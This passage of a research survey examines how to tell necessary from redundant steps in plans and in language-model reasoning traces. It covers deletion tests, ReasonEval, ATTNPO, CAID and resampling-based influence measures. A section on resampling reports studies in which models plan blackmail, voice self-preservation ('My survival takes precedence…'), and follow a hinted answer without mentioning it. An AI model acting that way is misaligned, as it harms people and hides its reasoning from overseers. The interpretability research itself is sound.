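The dependency test traces each fact the goal needs back to the last action that produced it, so it counts the microwave but not the stove. The test for whether an action produces something new counts the stove but not the microwave, because the water is already hot when the cup goes into the microwave. There are two shortest solutions, one with each appliance, so every action belongs to at least one of them.

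Under the first test, neither appliance is necessary, because the plan still works if only one is removed. But if both are removed, the water stays cold. Similarly, if a written reasoning trace includes the calculation 10 − 4 = 6 twice and later uses the 6, a reader can delete either line but not both.

### Redundant actions in a plan

Fink and Yang call a plan well-justified if removing any single action makes it fail. The plan with the two appliances isn't well-justified, but it contains two shorter plans that are. Checking actions one at a time can also miss waste, because some unnecessary actions can be removed only as a group.

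The running 24 Game trace shows this when one writes it as a list of moves:

13 − 9 = 4; 4 + 4 = 8; undo; 4 + 4 = 8; undo; 10 − 4 = 6; 4 × 6 = 24

Each undo splits the 8 back into two 4s. Deleting the first 4 + 4 = 8 leaves the undo after it with no 8 to split, and deleting that undo instead leaves the next move with no 4s to add. The same is true of the second detour, so all seven moves, including the pointless repeat, pass the single-deletion test, even though four of them can be deleted together.

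A plan is perfectly justified if no group of its actions, of any size, can be removed without breaking the plan. Of the seven moves, only the three in the direct solution pass this test. Lu and colleagues would also keep the first detour, because their definition counts dead ends as well as goals. ACPBench's questions about single actions and neighbouring pairs could detect either detour here, but not a detour whose moves are separated by other actions.

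Fink and Yang also described a quick way to find many such groups, which Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, later reinvented under the name Action Elimination. It works through the plan from the start:

1. Remove one action.
2. Go through the rest of the plan and also remove every action that is no longer possible.
3. If what remains still reaches the goal, keep the shorter plan. Otherwise, put everything back.
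4. Repeat with the next action.

In the 24 Game, removing 13 − 9 = 4 makes the goal unreachable, so the program puts it back. It then removes the first 4 + 4 = 8, along with the undo that follows, which is no longer possible. The remaining moves still reach 24, so the program leaves both out. It removes the second detour in the same way and ends with the direct solution.

Like language models, programs built for planning produce many redundant steps when they look for any plan instead of the best one. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) found that in one domain, 55% of the actions in one fast planner's plans were redundant, though this was an extreme case.

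### Finding the smallest sub-plan

Action Elimination is fast but can return a longer sub-plan than necessary. Salerno and colleagues give an example equivalent to turning on three lamps that are initially off. The plan turns on lamps 1 and 2 with a shared switch, turns both off again, and then turns on lamps 1, 3 and 2 one by one. The first two actions cancel out, so Action Elimination deletes them. That leaves three actions, none of which can be removed. But two actions from the original plan, using the shared switch to turn on lamps 1 and 2 and then turning on lamp 3, would have been enough.

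Each of the three remaining actions is therefore necessary to the plan, but Action Elimination deleted a loop that contained the start of a shorter plan. Removing every loop from a search trace carries the same risk, because a loop may contain something better than what follows it.

A minimal reduction is the plan with the lowest total action cost that can be made by only deleting actions from the original. Finding one is hard because a plan with 30 actions has over a billion subsets, whereas Action Elimination makes at most one pass through the rest of the plan for each action. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, explain that when a plan's actions have a fixed order, testing whether a single action can be removed is easy, but testing whether k actions can be removed is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every plan. Salerno and colleagues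 find minimal reductions by giving a planner the original plan and having it apply or skip each action in turn.

Even a minimal reduction needn't be a shortest solution to the problem. If a driver takes a long road through three towns, no leg of the journey can be left out, but there may be a shorter road that the driver didn't take.

*On Speeding Up Methods for Identifying Redundant Actions in Plans* (Med and Chrpa, 2022) defines a stricter notion, the plan action landmark, that handles interchangeable actions better. A plan action landmark belongs to no removable group of actions, so every reduction of the plan contains it. In the hot-water plan, only pouring is a landmark. The stove and microwave actions each appear in some reductions but not others, which describes them more accurately than "necessary" or "unnecessary".

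Finding every landmark is also hard in general, but a simple rule finds many of them. An action is a landmark if it supplies a fact that the goal or another landmark needs, and nothing else in the plan or the initial state supplies that fact. In the 24 Game trace, 4 × 6 = 24 is the only move that makes 24, and 10 − 4 = 6 is the only one that supplies its 6. The move 13 − 9 = 4 is the only one that uses up the 13, which the game requires. The rule therefore picks out exactly the three moves of the solution.

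Whether a step is necessary also depends on the plan's purpose. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study plans whose cost has come to exceed the budget, so some goals must be dropped. In their example, one action costs 10 and achieves one goal, and a second costs 5 and achieves a more valuable goal but can only follow the first. Both actions are necessary with a budget of 15, but with a budget of 10 the only useful reduction keeps the first action and gives up the more valuable goal. A written trace can also have several purposes, such as finding an answer, convincing a reader and guarding against mistakes, and a step may serve only one of them.

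### ReasonEval's redundancy score

Ordinary prose has no list of preconditions, so a program can't delete a sentence and replay the rest. One alternative is to train a model on people's labels. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, did this with ReasonEval, which learns from the positive, neutral and negative labels in PRM800K. For each step, the model gives a probability for each label, and two scores follow from these:

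validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

The table shows how this might work on the 24 Game, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 4 + 4 = 8, first time | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 + 4 = 8, repeated | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
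| "13 − 9 = 5" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The false equation gets a low redundancy score because Xia and colleagues count only valid steps as redundant. A solution's validity score is the lowest among its steps, here 0.10, and its redundancy score is the highest, here 0.85.

PRM800K's neutral steps are those that make no progress, so ReasonEval's redundancy score is closer to a measure of ineffectiveness than to any of the deletion tests. The score is much the same for the first try at 4 + 4 as for the repeat.

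ReasonEval detects redundancy much less reliably than errors. Xia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. Across seven versions of ReasonEval, the AUC for single steps was 80% to 93% for errors but only 67% to 72% for redundancy. Versions built on models that were better at mathematics found more errors but not more redundancy. Xia and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy.

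Taking the highest score also makes long solutions look worse. If each sound step independently had a 5% chance of a falsely high score, a solution with 20 sound steps would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such score. Xia and colleagues found that averaging the scores worked slightly better for detecting redundancy, but they kept the maximum because they hoped future models would be more precise.

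The score is still useful for choosing training data. Xia and colleagues started with 10,000 solutions and removed those with a redundancy score above 0.15, which left 71.9%. A model trained on the remaining solutions solved 21.8% of competition problems, compared with 20.3% after training on random subsets of the same size and 22.2% after training on the full set. Its solutions were about 6% shorter than those of the model trained on the full set.

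### ATTNPO's labelling rules

Written rules are another way to separate necessary steps from redundant ones. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave such rules to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to label each step of a correct solution as necessary, redundant or uncertain. The table applies the rules to the 24 Game.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | Necessary | A calculation that advances the solution |
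| 4 + 4 = 8, first time | Uncertain | Relevant, correct and new, but off the main line |
| Going back from 8, 10 | Necessary | Changes direction at a dead end |
| 4 + 4 = 8, repeated | Redundant | Adds nothing |
| "13 − 9 = 5, leaving 4, 5, 10" | Redundant | Wrong, and brings no progress |
| Solving the game again by another method | Redundant | The answer is already right |
| Stating the final answer | Necessary | The rules usually count it as such |

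These rules mostly test whether a step advances the solution, but they also count an unhelpful mistake as redundant, so a high share of redundant steps may reflect errors as well as padding. They count stating the final answer as necessary even if it only repeats the previous line. Like VersaPRM's labels, the "uncertain" label separates a reasonable attempt from a pointless one.

The three models agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.64 on one model's traces and 0.59 on another's. Nie and colleagues therefore kept only the steps on which all three labels matched. They also used only questions that a small model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight, because on harder questions, exploration that looks redundant may still help the model reach the answer.

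Nie and colleagues used these labels to look for signs of necessity inside the model that wrote the traces. For each attention head, a component that determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones, they measured how much attention a step's tokens received while the model wrote its final answer. The best head gave a necessary step more attention than a redundant one in 95% of pairs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. These figures are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues chose the best head on the same data and had already dropped the disputed steps.

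### Whether a check is necessary

Suppose the 24 Game trace ends with one more line: "Check: 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24, and each number appears once." The solution still works without this line, nothing depends on it, and no shortest solution contains it. The line confirms that the solution used each number once, but a reader could already see that.

The case for keeping the check is that no one can tell before running it whether the solution contains a mistake. Suppose a model answers 90% of problems correctly before checking, and the check finds and repairs 80% of its errors, raising its accuracy to 98%. The check still changes nothing in 92% of the traces, and a reader of one of those traces could call the check redundant.

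Checks can also do harm. If the check leads the model to abandon 2% of its right answers, accuracy still rises from 90% to 96.2%. But a model that started at 99.9% accuracy would fall to about 98%. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the solver errs and how reliable the check is, and a single trace shows neither. It also depends on what happens next, since checking the arithmetic is less useful if a program will test the answer.

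Under Nie and colleagues' rules, whether a check is necessary depends instead on its result. A check is necessary if it finds and corrects an error or adds essential justification, and is usually redundant otherwise. In the first example above, these rules would label the same habit of checking "necessary" in 8% of traces and "redundant" in most of the others. The labels describe finished traces reasonably well, but using them to guide training is riskier, because a model can't write only the checks that will find something.

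Nie and colleagues' training results suggest that the risk is modest on mathematics problems. They trained two models with a reward for short, correct answers. Their method, ATTNPO, also uses the attention scores to reduce the credit for steps that look redundant and remove penalties from steps that look necessary. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Small model, accuracy | Small model, tokens | Larger model, accuracy | Larger model, tokens |
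|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 8,005 | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| Reward for short, correct answers | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check" became much rarer during training. ATTNPO cut length by a further 23% and 31% compared with the simpler reward, and lost about half a point of accuracy. Much of the checking was apparently unnecessary, but both methods also made the models more accurate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has less need to check. These results therefore don't show that the original models could have safely stopped checking.

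### Five kinds of useless step

*Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, July 2026) tested whether judges detect steps that are correct but useless. Its benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, starts from 7,473 human-written solutions to school mathematics problems and adds one kind of useless material to each. In one solution, the original step calculates that ten adults at $8 each pay $80.

| Kind | What the altered solution contains |
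|---|---|
| Duplication | The same line again |
| Paraphrase | "10 multiplied by 8 equals 80" |
| Decomposition | Separate steps to identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result |
| Circular reasoning | 80 ÷ 10 = 8 and 8 × 10 = 80, which confirms the 80 |
| Irrelevance | A remark that the adults spent their money on tickets and not on snacks |

A program made the duplicates and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each kind that GPT-4o wrote. One irrelevant example, four decompositions and none of the circular examples broke their rules. The decompositions failed mainly because some calculations are too simple to divide further.

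They then measured the share of useless steps that each judge kept. A lower share is better. The last column gives the range for the original steps across the five kinds of solution.

| Judge | Duplicates | Paraphrases | Decomposed | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 65.6% | 73.4% | 79.2% | 48.1% | 15.1% | 96–99% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 77.8% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 37.6% | 3.3% | 91–96% |
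| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.7% | 89.0% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 95–96% |
| CAID | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 1.9% | 16.0% | 48–58% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model trained to find errors, kept 84% of plain duplicates. This is arguably right for a model that assesses correctness, since a repeated line is still true. ReasonEval's results are harder to excuse because its redundancy score is meant to detect unnecessary steps. It caught most irrelevant remarks but missed at least two-thirds of the steps in most of the other groups.

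The circular steps are checks that use division to confirm a multiplication. They are useless here because Lee and Yu added them to calculations that were already right. A judge that learned to delete every such step would also delete the ones that catch mistakes.

### How CAID works

CAID, the last judge in the table, is Lee and Yu's own metric. It needs no training or reference solution. One small model turns pieces of text into vectors, so that a program can compare their meaning by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction). Another, GPT-2, estimates how predictable the text is. CAID computes four signals for each step:

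- Local similarity is the cosine between the step and the one before it. Above 0.85, CAID marks the step for deletion.
- Relevance is the cosine between the step and the question. Below 0.25, CAID marks the step for deletion.
- Information density is the logarithm of the step's perplexity, a measure of how surprising its words are, divided by its length. Below 0.1, CAID marks the step for merging.
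- Semantic delta is 1 minus the cosine between the trace before the step and the trace after it. Below a threshold that starts at 0.03 and shrinks by 5% with each step, CAID marks the step for merging.

CAID keeps all other steps. It scores perfectly on duplicates because each copy is next to its original, and two identical lines have a cosine similarity of 1. In the 24 Game trace, the repeated 4 + 4 = 8 comes after "Back to 4, 4, 10", so local similarity compares it with that line and may miss the repetition.

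The density formula also penalises length heavily. The logarithm of perplexity is already an average per token, and CAID divides it by the number of tokens a second time. A step with a perplexity of 20 would fall below the threshold if it were longer than about 30 tokens, no matter how much it contributed.

The signals measure whether a step looks new and relevant, without checking the logic of the solution. This is closest to the test of whether the step adds something not yet established.

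### The compression test

To test whether the steps CAID marks as dispensable really are, Lee and Yu built PACE, a program that uses CAID's results to delete some steps and have a language model rewrite others more compactly, merging them with their neighbours. PACE stops a merge if the steps differ too much in meaning or the merged text is already dense.

They applied PACE to solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had written, with the final answers removed, and asked the model to answer from what remained. On school mathematics, PACE cut the tokens by 31% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. It cut the tokens by 53% on commonsense questions and 44% on science questions, and accuracy changed by less than a point on both. The table compares PACE with other ways of shortening the mathematics solutions. Each row that begins with "also" adds to the deletions above it.

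| Method | Fewer steps | Fewer tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Delete steps similar to the one before | 15.5% | 7.4% | 84.5% |
| Also delete steps of low relevance | 17.1% | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| Also delete steps of low density | 21.7% | 20.1% | 84.5% |
| Also delete steps of low semantic delta | 72.5% | 11.2% | 76.7% |
| Merge, without safeguards | 70.4% | 45.1% | 77.0% |
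| PACE | 53.5% | 31.0% | 81.1% |
| Delete 30% of steps at random | 30.0% | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Delete 50% of steps at random | 50.0% | 32.9% | 66.7% |

Lee and Yu compare PACE with deleting half the steps at random, which saved a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 15.3 points. That comparison favours PACE, because PACE mostly rewrites steps and so keeps much of their content. A fairer comparison is between random deletion and deletion based on the first three signals, and it shows that the choice of steps matters a good deal. Deletion based on those signals saved 20.1% of the tokens with 84.5% accuracy, while deleting 30% of steps at random saved 21.4% with 76.9%.

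The fourth signal, a low semantic delta, is a poor guide to which steps can be deleted. Removing these steps as well lowered accuracy to 5.4 points below that of the original solutions. It also saved fewer tokens, which is odd given that nearly three-quarters of the steps had been removed. Lee and Yu conclude that the low-delta steps connect parts of the solution and need to be merged rather than deleted. If so, these steps expressed necessary content in too many words.

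CAID also marked about half of the human-written steps in the original solutions, 98.5% of them for merging and only 1.5% for deletion. One marked step, "Each child's ticket is $4", comes straight after a calculation that gives 4 as the value for a child. Lee and Yu see this as a sign that people's solutions are wordier than they need to be. But the line also makes clear what the 4 stands for, and a metric that marks half of all ordinary steps may be too strict.

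The compression test can make steps look less necessary than they are, because the model may work out the missing results. With half its steps removed at random, the model still answered two-thirds of the problems correctly. If a solution to the 24 Game left out the line 10 − 4 = 6, most readers would fill it in without noticing, although the written derivation fails without it.

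## Whether a written step changes the model's answer

A solution may need a step that makes no difference to a model's chance of finding the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Boolean expressions, which combine the values "true" and "false". The value of "(true and false) or false" depends on the part in brackets, so a solution has to work that part out. But a strong model reaches the right answer in every rollout, whether the rollout starts before or after the step "true and false is false". The step therefore has zero advantage, even though it is logically necessary.

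A written step's influence is how much it changes the answer the model gives. A step can have a lot of influence without being logically necessary. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on track to answer 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of ending with the right answer rose sharply. The conversion wasn't logically necessary, because the model could have dropped the leading zero instead.

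### Four kinds of test

Researchers test influence by changing a trace and observing the answer. The tests measure different things.

| Test | What a changed answer shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the step and keep the rest | The model relied on the step's text | Steps that the model can rebuild, or that later lines repeat |
| Replace the step | The model used the step's content | Steps whose replacement the model notices and corrects |
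| Resample from before the step | The step changed where the model was heading | Necessary steps that the model nearly always writes |
| Stop after the step and ask for an answer | The step changed the model's provisional answer | Steps that only prepare a later calculation |

Researchers can delete or replace written steps even when the model is closed, but they usually need an open model to resample from the middle of its reasoning, read its internal activity or change its parameters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. Most of it also comes from mathematics, where a program can compare answers.

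Tests usually change a step only slightly. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adds a random offset between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a step, and deletes the step if it has no numbers. In the 24 Game, 10 − 4 = 6 might become 10 − 4 = 8. If the model still gives the original answer, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and gone back to 6.

Replacing a step with text the model wouldn't have written can also understate the step's influence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model considers blackmail or whistleblowing, and inserted sentences into its reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the model's decisions only slightly. Sentences of similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated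 the behaviour entirely.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied the deletion test to 16 models. They asked each model to reason step by step, removed one sentence, and had the model answer again from the question and the remaining sentences. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity", although it measures influence. They also gave each model the question with only one sentence of its reasoning and counted how often it still reached its original answer.

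The table shows some of the results for deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and for school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews: removal changes answer | Reviews: one sentence is enough | Mathematics: removal changes answer | Mathematics: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
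| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that individual steps matter to o4-mini's answers, while GPT-5.4's written reasoning about reviews does not affect its answers. Kimi-K2.5 appears to be a third case. It solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing a sentence hardly ever changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs to write something out but no particular step matters.

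The highest rates of changed answers are doubtful. The review task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time, even when given the review and a sentence of its own reasoning. Many of its replies were probably blank or unreadable, which would count as changed answers. The same problem could explain why Kimi-K2.5 scored only 3% on reviews without written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but scores near 0% on a two-way choice make one more likely. On another task, correcting the program that reads the answers lowered Claude's rate of changed answers from 73% to 3.5%.

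Unreadable replies would raise the rates, so the low rates are more trustworthy. But a low rate doesn't show that the reasoning is unused, because the model can reread the review or redo a missing calculation. A trace may also contain several routes to the answer, and two complete routes would be enough to bring the rate down to zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue that with k independent routes, removing a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. But under that bound, a rate of 0.1% means there can be at most 1,000 routes.

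They attribute the high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. One of their main counterexamples is Grok-4, which reasons at length but supposedly lacks this training. Its developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained, and they classified it by its behaviour, so its low rates can't also be used as evidence for the explanation.

### Resampling from before a step

Bogdan and colleagues avoid editing the trace. For each sentence S, they sample 100 rollouts that continue after S and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence T. They keep the rollouts in which T differs in meaning from S and compare the final answers:

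importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q, it equals Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when p and q are identical.

One study tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten competition problems, using one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, had more influence than calculations. Stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an answer instead made calculations seem most important. A likely reason is that a plan largely determines which calculations follow, but the model can't give the resulting answer until it has done them. In one problem, which involved the number 66666, forcing answers did not reveal the importance of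 the 13th sentence.

The model may also rebuild the missing idea after resampling, by expressing it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever the idea returns, and define its resilience as the number of rounds needed to remove it. They then calculate importance using only the rollouts in which no later sentence resembles S.

This method was applied to four models in the blackmail scenario. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, so they had almost no influence on the decision. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence. The comparison is imperfect because rollouts in which a persistent idea never returns are unusual and may differ in other ways.

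Steps that each have little effect can also change the answer together. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of these traces into prompts without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Testing one step at a time could therefore make every sentence in such a trace look unimportant.

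### Divergence and advantage

Du and colleagues measure influence by advantage instead of divergence. They use the definitions of value and advantage given earlier, but usually count a rollout as a success if it ends with the trace's own final answer, right or wrong:

A(s, a) = P(same final answer | s, a) − P(same final answer | s)

Self-advantage measures how much a step moves the model toward its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a 24 Game trace wrongly concludes that no solution exists, the step that leads the model to this conclusion has a positive self-advantage, though it lowers the chance of a correct answer.

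The table compares self-advantage with the divergence between the answers before and after a step. It uses natural logarithms and invented probabilities for a trace that ends with the answer 19.

| Effect of the step | Before | After | Self-advantage | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 19 | 19: 0.3; 20: 0.7 | 19: 0.7; 20: 0.3 | +0.40 | 0.34 |
| Away from 19 | 19: 0.7; 20: 0.3 | 19: 0.3; 20: 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.34 |
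| Between other answers | 18: 0.1; 19: 0.5; 20: 0.4 | 18: 0.4; 19: 0.5; 20: 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its final answer or away from it, and it can be large even when probability shifts only among the other answers. It is therefore less suitable for explaining why the model gave its answer, but better for detecting any change in the answers' probabilities.

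The measures also differ in what they compare a step with. Advantage compares it with the model's usual behaviour, which includes writing that same step. Bogdan and colleagues compare it only with different steps. Du and colleagues prove that the corresponding version of advantage is

A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes the step. Suppose a model writes a step 90% of the time, always succeeds after it, and succeeds 20% of the time after anything else. Its chance of success beforehand is 0.92, so the step's advantage is only 0.08, but compared with the alternatives the step raises the chance by 0.80. This comes closer to necessity, but it is hard to estimate when the model rarely writes anything else.

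### How many steps change the outcome

Du and colleagues used 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school problems to the AIME competition. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote ten solutions to each problem with their thinking mode off. The smallest model also solved problems from three of the benchmarks with thinking mode on. The researchers split the solutions at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts after each step.

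With 50 rollouts at each point, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more in the probability of the final answer. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. Du and colleagues therefore assume that this probability stays constant over a stretch of steps and then jumps. A changepoint detection algorithm finds the most likely places for the jumps, using all the rollouts in the stretches on either side. A stretch of 25 steps, for example, provides 1,250 rollouts.

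They call a step consequential if the probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95% and the algorithm can attribute the jump to that one step. In simulations, this method found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but only about half of those of 0.15, so it misses many smaller influences. It also often attributed a gradual rise over five steps to a single step, though at most 13% of the real solutions in any group showed signs of such a rise.

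By this standard, about 2% of the steps written by the 1.7-billion-parameter model without thinking mode were consequential (1.8% on one set of test problems and 2.3% on another). With thinking mode on, the figure was about 0.5%. Even so, almost every solution to an AIME problem contained at least one consequential step. In correct solutions written without thinking mode, the steps most often consequential were expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. In wrong solutions, the step most often consequential was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up its answer at the end.

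Two self-checks in one geometry solution show how hard it is to recognise which steps change a model's answer. In the first, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to find a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

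A model may still need its written reasoning even when no step is consequential. Thinking mode raised the share of responses that already had a high chance of success at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the rollouts from that first step still contain written reasoning that the model may have needed.

A prompt can also determine the answer before the model writes any steps. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved wrongly, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert favoured one answer, only 15% did, and the model nearly always agreed with the expert.

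### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models can pick out the consequential steps by reading the solution. Each judge saw the problem, the correct answer, the full solution and one step, and rated how much the step changed the chance of the final answer. They also fine-tuned models, called critics, on the rollout results to predict that chance.

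The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a judge ranks the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.02 because few steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score less than 1 because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half.

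| | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics, score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling, score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Trained critics, share of top 0.5% that are consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

These figures are for new solutions from the benchmarks used in training. Without training, the best judge scored a ninth of the ceiling on those benchmarks and a sixth on one the critics hadn't trained on. Trained critics did much better on wrong solutions, perhaps partly because the consequential step is often the final answer, which is easy to spot. In correct solutions, they identified few of the steps that had led the model to its answer.

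The largest judges and critics had 27 or 32 billion parameters, so frontier models might do better. But larger critics weren't much better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains limited information about a step's influence on the answer. This also helps explain why process reward models, which read the same text, have trouble predicting value.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked how the model's provisional answer changed over the trace. They cut the trace after each sentence i, added a phrase asking for the final answer, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, pᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only traces in which written reasoning clearly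 improved the model's answer.

Confidence usually rose abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The timing depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the text after that consisted of doubts and checks that didn't change the provisional answer.

This is compatible with the finding that most steps have no advantage, because a rollout shows the answer the model will eventually reach, while a forced answer shows what it would say now. In the Boolean example, evaluating the bracket may make a forced answer much more reliable even though every rollout would have succeeded without it. A boundary can therefore come at a calculation whose result an earlier plan had already made likely.

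The researchers also changed random numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the full trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% stayed the same. When they changed 50% of the numbers instead, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact solution before the boundary. The later text is therefore largely redundant, though changing half of its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

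Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary while a model is still reasoning. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final one. In the most favourable settings, stopping when the probe detected a final answer saved a median of 55% of the reasoning tokens. In the main test of accuracy, on competition mathematics, stopping early kept 89% of the full accuracy while saving 39% of the tokens, or 98% while saving 26%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

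Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have uses their tests don't measure, such as calibrating the model's confidence or supporting a follow-up question.

### Removable steps in a model's activations

The useful beginning of a trace, before its redundant end, may also contain removable steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps that still led five open models to the right answer. They first cut each trace to the shortest opening that was enough, and removed sentences that gave the answer away. They then deleted steps one at a time, keeping each deletion only if the remaining text passed two tests.

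The first test is sufficiency, the share of five sampled answers that are right. The second is attainability, which asks whether the model could plausibly have written the shortened text T:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full trace)).

PPL is the model's perplexity on the text, given the problem. Both scores had to be at least 0.8. Without the second test, the sentence "The answer is 19" could replace a whole derivation.

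When steps were deleted in an order based on the model's internal signals, 18–31% of the steps remained in the shortened traces. Random order left 22–33%, so using the signals helped only a little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro selected and ranked the steps by reading them, 31–43% remained, which is worse than random.

Nikankin and colleagues next trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, even though they used only the model's activity up to the end of the step, before the model had written the later steps that would use it. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels came from a method that uses the model's internal signals, which may favour the probes, and the researchers left out steps that were hard to classify. Still, this result and the poor performance of Du and colleagues' judges suggest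 that a step's importance is hard to judge from its text.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Later steps may preserve the information in a deleted one, so Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, change the model instead of the trace. Their method has three stages:

1. Stop the trace just before step n and record the answer aₙ that the model would give at that point.
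2. Adjust the model's parameters so that it becomes less likely to write step n there, while keeping its behaviour on other traces as similar as possible.
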